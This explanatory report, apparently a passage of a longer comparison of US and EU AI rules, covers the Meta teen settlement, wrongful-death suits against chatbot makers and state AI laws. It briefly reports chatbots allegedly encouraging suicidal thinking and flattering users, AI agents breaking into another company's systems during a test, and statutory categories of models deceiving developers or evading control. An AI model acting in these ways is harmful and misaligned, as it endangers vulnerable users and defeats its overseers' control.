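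Virkkunen's statement describes the law fairly well. Article 55 mentions development as well as use, and the Commission lists loss of control as a systemic risk. But the statement overstates how prepared Europe is. The AI Office had 38 safety staff in July and, as far as the public knows, has so far only sent questions. It has yet to show that it can examine a frontier model, find a danger that the developer missed or played down, and get the developer to fix it before anyone is harmed.

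## How American courts impose rules on technology companies

On 26 August 2026, two days after the AI Office sent its first questions to developers, a federal judge in Oakland, California, ordered Meta to cut teenagers off from Instagram and Facebook after two hours a day. The limit came from a lawsuit, as Virkkunen said American protections often do, and no legislature had voted for it. The order is mostly about social media, but plaintiffs have also filed dozens of newer lawsuits against AI companies. So far, those have led to settlements and voluntary changes more often than to court orders.

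### From complaint to court order

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what the company did and which law it broke. Anyone who says the company injured them can file one. A state attorney general can also file one without an injured client, because state consumer-protection statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices and let the attorney general enforce the ban.

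Thirty-three states sued Meta in October 2023. According to PPC Land's (2026) review of the judgment and its exhibits, the states alleged that Meta had used its platforms to "entice, engage, and ultimately ensnare" young people while misleading the public about the risks. They also alleged that it had collected data on children under 13 in violation of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 federal law.

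After the complaint, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath, in a stage called discovery. This gives a plaintiff powers rather like the Commission's under the AI Act. But documents used at trial usually become public, while the AI Office's dialogues with developers stay private.

The company meanwhile tries to end the case on legal grounds. It can argue early on that the complaint describes nothing illegal, or after discovery that the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a trial to resolve. Meta made the second argument and lost in June 2026. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found factual disputes over deception, harmful design, and what Meta knew about users under 13. She also ruled that, if COPPA applied to Meta, the company had not met the law's requirements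 on parental notice and consent. A ruling like this makes settling more attractive because the company would go to trial with part of its defence already rejected.

The trial opened on 18 August. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) describes it as a bellwether, or test trial, involving four states (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey). ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture* reports that 29 states took the case to trial. Both are probably right, with the other 25 states waiting to see how the four would do.

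Meta settled on 25 August, in the trial's second week, after more than two years of negotiations between the two sides. Fifty-one attorneys general joined the agreement, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join, and Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion.

A settlement spares both sides the appeals that follow a contested order. *US Courts Emerge as Tech's Sheriff* (Echikson, 2026) gives the example of Apple, which a federal judge ordered to drop its fees on payments made outside its app store. Apple appealed and the Supreme Court has agreed to hear the case, so the final rule is still unknown. Without a settlement, the states suing Meta could have won at trial and then waited years for any change to Instagram.

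In the last step, a judge turns the private agreement into a court order. In their *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), the attorneys general and Meta asked the court to enter the agreement as a consent judgment, and Gonzalez Rogers signed it the same day. The docket had initially allowed until 9 September for responses, according to ComplexDiscovery. Outsiders therefore had practically no time to comment on terms that will govern how most American teenagers use two of the largest social networks, whereas a legislature would at least have had to debate them.

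### What Meta agreed to do

Meta must by default limit users under 18 to two hours a day across its covered platforms combined, and only a parent can loosen the limit. Time spent sending messages, changing settings or watching a video of at least 22 minutes does not count, so a teenager who has used up the two hours on short clips can still watch a long video. Meta may not suggest this. It must also count a teenager's linked accounts as one, and use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to look for unlinked ones.

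A second default blocks teenagers from the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., again with messaging exempt. Meta must mute most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. It must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, hide the number of likes, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a chronological feed of posts from friends and followed accounts.

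All of this depends on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. Within a year, Meta must apply age checks to every covered user in the settling states, and the agreement sets maximum error rates for these checks. A licensed commercial method may misclassify as adults at most 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of those aged 13 to 15. For Meta's own methods, the limits are 14% and 7% in the first year, and 10% and 5% in the second. These requirements are much more exact than anything in the AI Act's rules for frontier models.

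An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff. The auditor will report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general and publish summaries, and the courts can enforce or change the terms. JURIST notes that a parent or teenager cannot sue Meta for breaking the agreement, so enforcement depends on the attorneys general staying interested after news coverage declines.

The agreement took effect on 27 August and gives Meta four months to introduce the interruptions and the chronological feed, and about six months to make other product changes. The main changes were therefore not due by early December 2026.

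### The payments and the clause about TikTok and YouTube

News reports put the settlement at $17 billion, $17.1 billion or $18 billion. The exhibits list exact payments for each state, which PPC Land added up:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed annual instalments | $11.66 billion |
| Separate complaints about Facebook user data shared with third parties | $0.46 billion |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $0.08 billion |
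| Guaranteed total | $12.19 billion |
| Ten further instalments that depend on Meta's competitors | $5.02 billion |
| Maximum | $17.21 billion |

JURIST reaches roughly $18 billion by adding the Texas settlement, which probably explains why Meta and several news outlets used the higher number.

These are large sums, but Meta pays them slowly. The guaranteed instalments come to about $1.17 billion a year. Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate it takes in a year's instalment in less than two days. It may well lose more than that if teenagers spend fewer hours on its apps.

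The $5.02 billion is the unusual part of the agreement. If three named competitors (Snap, TikTok and YouTube) all come under equivalent limits, Meta's limits tighten to one hour per app, within the same two-hour total, and the night block widens to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The condition is met whether the competitors accept the limits in an agreement with a state, have them imposed by law, or adopt them voluntarily and pass an outside audit. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says only that the daily limit "will drop to one hour", but a teenager who uses both Instagram and Facebook would still get two hours in total.

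A further condition for Meta to owe the extra money is that any of the three competitors with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe the state, or a group of the settling states, at least as much as Meta's conditional payments there. If this condition isn't met for a state within ten years, Meta keeps that state's share.

Echikson writes that Meta has built in a financial incentive to encourage its competitors to follow, though the incentive mostly applies to the states. TikTok gains nothing by accepting a time limit, but the states collect up to $5 billion more if they can sue TikTok and its peers into accepting one or pass laws that require it. Meta would then pay more, but teenagers who hit the limit on Instagram could no longer simply move to an app without one. On the day of the settlement, Meta (2026) publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

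### How the judgment differs from a law

The judgment binds only Meta and the governments that signed, whereas a statute with the same contents would apply to every company that met its definitions. The judgment does not prevent YouTube, for example, from showing videos to 14-year-olds at three in the morning.

Most of the judgment's obligations expire after ten years, but the two-hour limit and the midnight block expire after five unless the competitors join. A child who is seven in 2026 may well turn 13, the minimum age for an account, after both have expired.

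The settlement doesn't resolve any legal question either. Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability. Under the agreement, the settlement doesn't establish a standard of care (the level of caution the law expects of a company) or serve as a precedent in states that didn't take part or in other countries. A family suing TikTok can't use it to prove that a responsible company would have set a two-hour limit. Families and school districts can keep suing Meta itself, and EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) says thousands of such lawsuits continue.

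In one respect, though, the judgment is harder to challenge than a state law, because it bars Meta and the other parties from arguing later that federal law preempts it. Companies regularly use that argument against state statutes. More generally, a company can agree to restrictions that it might have defeated in court if a legislature had imposed them, which is partly why American officials sometimes get further by suing than by legislating.

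The judgment does little about AI. The California Attorney General's list of its main terms covers feeds, filters, notifications and age checks, but doesn't include limits on what Meta's chatbots may say to a teenager. The agreement's definition of a new competitor mentions chatbots only to exclude companies whose main product is one. Time spent messaging doesn't count towards the daily limit, so a teenager's conversation with a Meta chatbot in a message window probably doesn't either. The states kept their claims from certain other investigations of Meta, but the letter identifying those investigations isn't attached to the agreement, so it's unclear whether any of them concern chatbots.

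### Families against chatbot companies

The chatbot cases began with Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued it in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. Garcia claimed that the chatbot was a defective product that lacked adequate safeguards for minors, and that the company had failed to warn parents.

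A federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, without disclosing the terms. No court decided whether the chatbot had caused a death.

In November 2025, before the settlement, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This rule is stricter than anything Meta accepted. The lawsuits were probably a large part of the reason for it, although legislators and regulators were also pressing the company. But because Character.AI adopted the rule voluntarily, no court can punish it for dropping the rule.

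*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known case against the maker of ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in San Francisco in August 2025. They claimed that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and given him information about methods, and that OpenAI had released the model behind it, GPT-4o, without enough safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than a hundred times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

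Other families followed, and in February 2026 the court in San Francisco ordered twelve such cases to proceed together. One judge now handles the preliminary rulings for suits from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion to combine the cases, which describes eight of them. Five of the eight are about the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A rule about minors would not have protected the three adults.

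Families continue to file new suits against OpenAI. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, were among those who sued in October. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. When KQED published its report on 1 December 2026, the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

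A separate wrongful-death suit is going ahead in federal court. OpenAI argued that the suit should be halted in favor of the state proceedings, but Judge Seeborg refused because he doubted that the state cases would resolve it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that he found significant differences between the cases, particularly in their theories of liability. OpenAI therefore has to defend itself in state and federal court at the same time and could receive conflicting rulings.

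After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. In February 2026, citing low use, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The timing of the parental controls suggests that the lawsuit at least sped up their release. As with Character.AI, though, no court ordered either change.

One of the few court orders restricting a chatbot concerns a single user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend, recently released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before she sued. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give the man's chat logs to her lawyers. Her lawyer said this took less than one business day. Courts can move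 quickly when someone faces immediate danger and the remedy is narrow, but redesigning a product used by hundreds of millions of people would be a much broader remedy.

### States against OpenAI

State attorneys general are now trying to repeat with OpenAI what they did with Meta. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, although each was filed in its own state's court.

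The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, saying it told parents and the public that its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include dangerous medical advice and conversations that encouraged violence, suicide or delusions. They also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that it claimed for its app. The states also say OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Both claims closely follow the case against Meta.

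A state suing for deception generally has to prove only that the company made misleading statements to consumers, while a family has to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. The state can also ask for an order changing the company's conduct. So if American courts impose design rules on chatbots, they are more likely to do so through the states' suits than through the families'. If the October suits last as long as the Meta case did, they will end in August 2029.

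Some of the claims go beyond conversations with users. All eight complaints raise the danger of autonomous agents committing computer crimes, and Iowa's has a separate count about how OpenAI tests such agents. California then sued on 16 November, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. California's suit is the closest thing in American courts to the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, because it concerns what a developer must do to keep a model under control while testing it. By early December no court had ruled on the claim, and there was no sign that the suit had changed OpenAI's products.

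### A suit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that the technology could threaten humanity.

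No court has ruled on any part of the case, and it will probably struggle. A private plaintiff under California's unfair-competition law has to show that it lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert resources to respond to the practice, so the non-profits may meet it. They would then have to persuade a judge to halt an industry over a harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. Judges usually leave such decisions to legislatures, and it would be strange for one California court to make this one.

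### Copyright

The largest AI settlement so far came from a lawsuit by authors who accused Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, of using their books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which American copyright law allows, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

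Anthropic did not have to retrain or withdraw Claude, so the effect is on how developers get their training material. In this area, American courts have arguably had more effect than the AI Act, whose copyright duties many developers were slow to meet. However, the courts have done nothing to inform the public about what is in the training data.

### The Los Angeles verdict and the companies' defences

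In most of the AI cases, courts have yet to rule on the defendants' main defences. The best guide to how they might rule is a social media case. On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman, known in court as K.G.M., who had started using their apps as a child and said they had damaged her mental health. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

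The verdict came in a test case for a large group of similar suits, and one of the ChatGPT cases may come to play the same role. It ordered the companies to pay but not to change anything, and its wider effect came from what it suggested about the other cases. In May, Meta joined Google, TikTok and Snap in settling the first federal test case brought by a school district. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, noted that the companies had chosen that case to go first.

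The Los Angeles plaintiff had to get around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another", which covers most of what people post on social media. K.G.M.'s lawyers avoided it by challenging the design of the apps, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, and the judge told jurors not to hold the companies liable for other people's content. An appeals court could still decide that design and content can't be separated, because endless scrolling does little harm without content that people want to see.

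Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to this protection. ChatGPT generates its own answers, so they are hard to describe as information provided by another. A company could argue that the answers derive from other people's writing in the training data or from the user's prompts, but a court would have to stretch the statute to accept that. This is the main reason an AI developer is easier to sue than a social network.

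The companies also rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through damages in a lawsuit. Character.AI argued in the Garcia case that its chatbot's output was speech that its users had a right to receive. Judge Anne Conway wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, and the case settled before she had to decide. The question is difficult because a chatbot's words look like speech to the person reading them, and a rule that lets courts punish harmful answers might also let a state punish answers it finds politically offensive. A later court could well rule for the companies, at least on claims about what a chatbot says rather than how long it keeps a teenager talking.

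Causation is harder to predict because it depends on the facts of each case. In Los Angeles, the defendants blamed difficulties in the plaintiff's family life. But the jurors only had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, even if it had other causes, and they found that it was. Unlike K.G.M., families suing OpenAI have a transcript of what the product said to the person who died. But OpenAI can search the same transcript for every time the chatbot recommended a helpline, and a jury may also hear that the person was in serious distress before ever opening the app.

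The last obstacle is whether a chatbot is a "product". If it is, its maker can owe damages for a defect even if it was careful, under a rule called strict liability. The rule was developed for physical goods. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a book about wild mushrooms whose readers had become badly ill after relying on it, because the defect was in the book's ideas and not in the physical book. In the Garcia case, Conway similarly treated Character.AI's app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a chatbot that flatters its users, since flattery is both a design decision and something the chatbot says.

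Plaintiffs can win even if the judge doesn't consider an app to be a product. The Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, threw out the strict liability claims in 2023 because she didn't consider social media apps to be products, but the jury still found the companies liable for negligence, which requires only that they were careless. The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases are making both kinds of claim. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes them as "applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology".

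Half of the eight cases in the Volokh Conspiracy breakdown also use negligence per se. If a company breaks a statute meant to prevent a certain kind of injury, and someone suffers that injury, the court can treat the breach itself as evidence of carelessness. The plaintiff then doesn't have to argue about what a reasonable AI company would have done. Until recently there were few statutes about AI, so plaintiffs have relied on older ones. The suit before Judge Seeborg, for instance, accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence. Every new state law on chatbots could give plaintiffs a more suitable statute, unless the legislature bars them from using it this way.

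## How American states write their own AI laws

Two California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. One lets a person harmed by a companion chatbot sue the company that runs it for breaking the statute. The other puts duties on developers of frontier models, and only the state attorney general can seek penalties under it. Both laws set rules in advance, which supports Virkkunen's conclusion that American protections resemble European ones, but not her explanation, which was mostly about courts.

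### How many laws there are

The Next Web reported that Virkkunen counted hundreds of state-level rules. The largest figures cited are for bills, most of which fail. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, state legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Nearly 100 of the 2024 bills, about one in six, became law. IAPP (2026) cites a narrower count by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which found 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025.

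"Hundreds" is still right even if only enacted laws count. Babwah Brennen (2026) reported in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that states enacted 159 AI laws in 2025 and 109 in the first half of 2026, for a total of 268, not including 65 laws on data centers that were counted separately. The law firm Orrick's tracker, *AI Law Center*, listed more than 160 state AI laws in December 2025 (Orrick, 2025) and more than 200 by the following spring (Orrick, 2026). The totals probably differ because there is no agreed definition of an AI law.

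Most of these laws impose no duties on a company like OpenAI. Orrick sorts them into categories such as health care, deepfakes and government use, and its spring additions included an Idaho law on AI in schools. A deepfake law usually punishes the person who makes or spreads the picture, and some other laws only set up a task force. The IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers only laws that govern private-sector AI, had a short list of signed laws, with three from California and a few from states such as Colorado, New York and Utah. Virkkunen's number is accurate, but only perhaps two dozen statutes support the case that states regulate AI companies, and most of those are about chatbots.

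### California's SB 53

California passed the first American law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Developers have had to comply since 1 January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could enforce the EU's rules for such models.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens of text roughly meets the EU threshold. With the same text, it would need a trillion parameters to reach California's. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold, which no California agency can do. The state's Department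 of Technology must recommend changes to the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

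Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so it's unclear what happens to a smaller one that ignores these duties.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes most of the harms in the lawsuits against OpenAI, since a chatbot encouraging one teenager's suicide is far below the threshold.

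Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for not following what it wrote. The law does not itself require the developer to reduce these risks to a particular level. Legislators reasoned that the main developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough for the public to rely on them. Making the promises enforceable is a gain, but it also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep them vague. A company can also weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

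The duty to report incidents covers only four categories. The first two are theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model, either of which counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The third is harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is deception by a model that is aimed at getting around the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

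The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much this leaves out. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to tell California only if its models had also deceived the company in the way the statute describes, though it did notify the EU under the AI Act.

SB 53 gives whistleblowers more protection. A developer may not silence or punish a safety employee who reports a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The employee can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. If they show that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. These rules cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed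 the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York's RAISE Act and its imitators

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when legislators first passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it. She said in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

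The final text of New York's RAISE Act uses California's thresholds and most of its wording. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the rewrite dropped a separate test in the original, a training cost above $100 million. The rewrite also removed the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model.

New York added some requirements of its own. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office, which can write further rules on reporting and publication. They must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they develop or run a frontier model in the state, and they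 face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it is missing. This is a registration scheme rather than a licence because the office doesn't approve the model.

Only a few states have followed. Babwah Brennen describes an Illinois bill that adds yearly third-party audits of frontier models, and a Connecticut law that protects whistleblowers at frontier developers but requires no risk assessments or incident reports. Governor J.B. Pritzker has since signed the Illinois bill, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026). The audits would fill the largest gap in the other two laws, under which the state must largely trust the developer's account of its own testing. In May 2026, a New York senator introduced a bill to add outside verification there, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026).

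### The frontier laws beside the European duties

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Safety framework | Written under the code, for the AI Office | Published by large developers | Published "in detail" by large developers |
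| Risk assessment | Must assess and reduce systemic risks; full report to the AI Office | Public summary at release; regular summaries on internal use to the state | As in California |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | General EU directive of 2019 | Specific protection for safety staff | None in the act |
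| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general; safety staff can sue over retaliation | Attorney general; the new office for missing filings |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The documents are much the same, so a company could probably adapt a single safety framework for all three governments. The legal duties differ more. The AI Act requires a developer to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can decide that the developer hasn't done enough. Neither state law has such a requirement, so a prosecutor has to show that the company broke its own framework, missed a report or misled people.

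The fines differ even more. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million in Europe. California can fine it at most $1 million per violation, or about 0.005% of its turnover, so the state would need hundreds of violations to approach the European maximum. The states also lack the Commission's power to demand access to a model, or to have one restricted or recalled.

California is more open than the EU. Its residents can read a developer's framework and summaries of its risk assessments, while the EU's AI Office keeps much of what it receives private. Journalists and rival researchers can therefore check whether a company keeps its published promises, which matters if the regulator is short of staff. However, incident reports are confidential in both California and New York. California's first public summary of them is due from January 2027, and New York's a year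 later.

### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado regulates the use of AI in decisions about people's lives, as the EU's high-risk rules do. Its first law, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators moved the start date from February to June 2026, then replaced the law before it took effect. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, business groups had objected to the risk-management programmes and impact assessments it required. The new law drops both requirements, and Babwah Brennen sees the change as part of a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in the states.

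The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services when an automated system's output has more than a minor influence on the result. It has no threshold for computing power or company size. It does not cover a general chatbot if the maker neither markets it for such decisions nor permits that use.

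A landlord in Denver who uses software to score applicants for a flat must post a notice saying so. After rejecting an applicant, the landlord has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played and how to find out more. The applicant can then ask which system was used and what kinds of data it used, correct mistakes in the data, and request a review by a person with the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply defer to the score. But the landlord has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so an applicant's right to one will depend largely on how the attorney general interprets those words.

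The software company must tell the landlord what the system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and what its known limitations are. Both must keep records for three years.

A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer-protection act, which allows penalties of up to $20,000. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and according to BillTrack50, a legislative database, must first give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem. 葉 reports that this grace period ends in 2030 and doesn't apply to deliberate or repeated violations. Applicants can't sue under the new law, but they can still bring a discrimination case under older laws. In such a case, the developer and user share liability according to fault.

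Colorado's rules will apply eleven months before the EU's high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed to December 2027. For most of 2027, a rejected tenant or job applicant in Denver will have rights under a dedicated AI law that an applicant in Berlin will not yet have. The European rules will require more of companies, including risk management before anyone uses the system, while Colorado's rules mostly help people after a decision has gone against them.

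California's own regulations on automated decisions start on the same day. They apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different".

### Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who does business in the state or develops or deploys an AI system there, whatever their size. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it regulates private companies mostly through a short list of prohibitions. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to infringe constitutional rights. The law also bans systems built solely to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

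The Texas law bans discrimination through AI only when it is intentional, and an unequal result isn't enough to prove intent. A company that carelessly sells hiring software that rejects older applicants therefore doesn't break the law. Government agencies have further duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and may not use AI to score citizens on their behaviour.

The attorney general alone enforces the act and must give a company 60 days to correct a violation. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. Companies that follow a recognised risk-management standard, such as the one from NIST, the federal standards agency, have a defence. The act is more useful against deliberate abuse than against the careless design that most of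 the lawsuits are about.

### Companion chatbots

States have been most active in regulating chatbots that act as friends or partners. New York's law came into force in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, two months later. Neither has a revenue or computing threshold. Both require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. New York requires operators to remind every user at least every three hours, while California requires reminders every three hours, along with measures against sexual content, for users the operator knows to be minors.

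The requirement on suicidal thoughts also covers adults, who account for several of the deaths behind the ChatGPT lawsuits. The requirement is modest, though, and having a procedure doesn't ensure that it works. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam Raine to seek help before he died.

The two states enforce these laws differently. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. In California, SB 243 lets an injured user sue for $1,000 per violation or the actual damage, whichever is greater, and recover legal fees. It also gives families a rule written for chatbots; earlier plaintiffs had to rely on rules about defective goods or unlicensed psychologists. The RAISE Act and Colorado's law on decisions don't allow private suits.

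Fourteen more states enacted companion-chatbot or similar laws in the first half of 2026. Babwah Brennen found that Democrats fully controlled six of those states and Republicans eight, and that most of the laws built on California's and New York's. The parties disagree mainly about age checks and parental supervision, which Republican-backed bills are more likely to require. Colorado's law takes effect in January 2027.

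In 2026, California legislators also considered requiring a risk assessment before a companion chatbot is released. Two children's safety bills on companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119, had each passed one house by August, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). Requiring risk assessments before release would bring California close to what the DSA now requires of ChatGPT.

### How one state's law reaches the whole country

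Companies rarely train a separate frontier model for each state, because training is expensive and a model's dangerous abilities don't depend on where the user lives. If OpenAI strengthens its safeguards against theft to comply with its California framework, it protects the same weights that serve customers in Ohio. Anyone can read the framework online, and an audit for Illinois would cover the same model that Texans use.

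New York's RAISE Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and a developer that wants to operate nationwide can hardly stay out of New York. Two or three large states can therefore set minimum standards for the whole country, much as the EU hopes to do for the world.

This works much less well for rules about how companies treat people. Colorado's law protects the state's residents and people seeking opportunities there, so an employer can explain its rejections in Colorado without doing so in Wyoming. A chatbot company can switch on age checks or reminders according to the user's location. A company can also leave a state, as the social network Bluesky did in August 2025 when it blocked users in Mississippi because it didn't want to comply with the state's age-verification law. A small state has less power than California to prevent this, because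 losing its customers costs a company less.

Whistleblower protections also differ by state. SB 53 protects a safety researcher in San Francisco, but the RAISE Act gives nothing comparable to a colleague in the same company's New York office. Even a rule with national effects depends on officials in one state to enforce it. If California's attorney general decides not to pursue a breach, a Texan who relied on the published framework can't enforce it.

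### Enforcement so far

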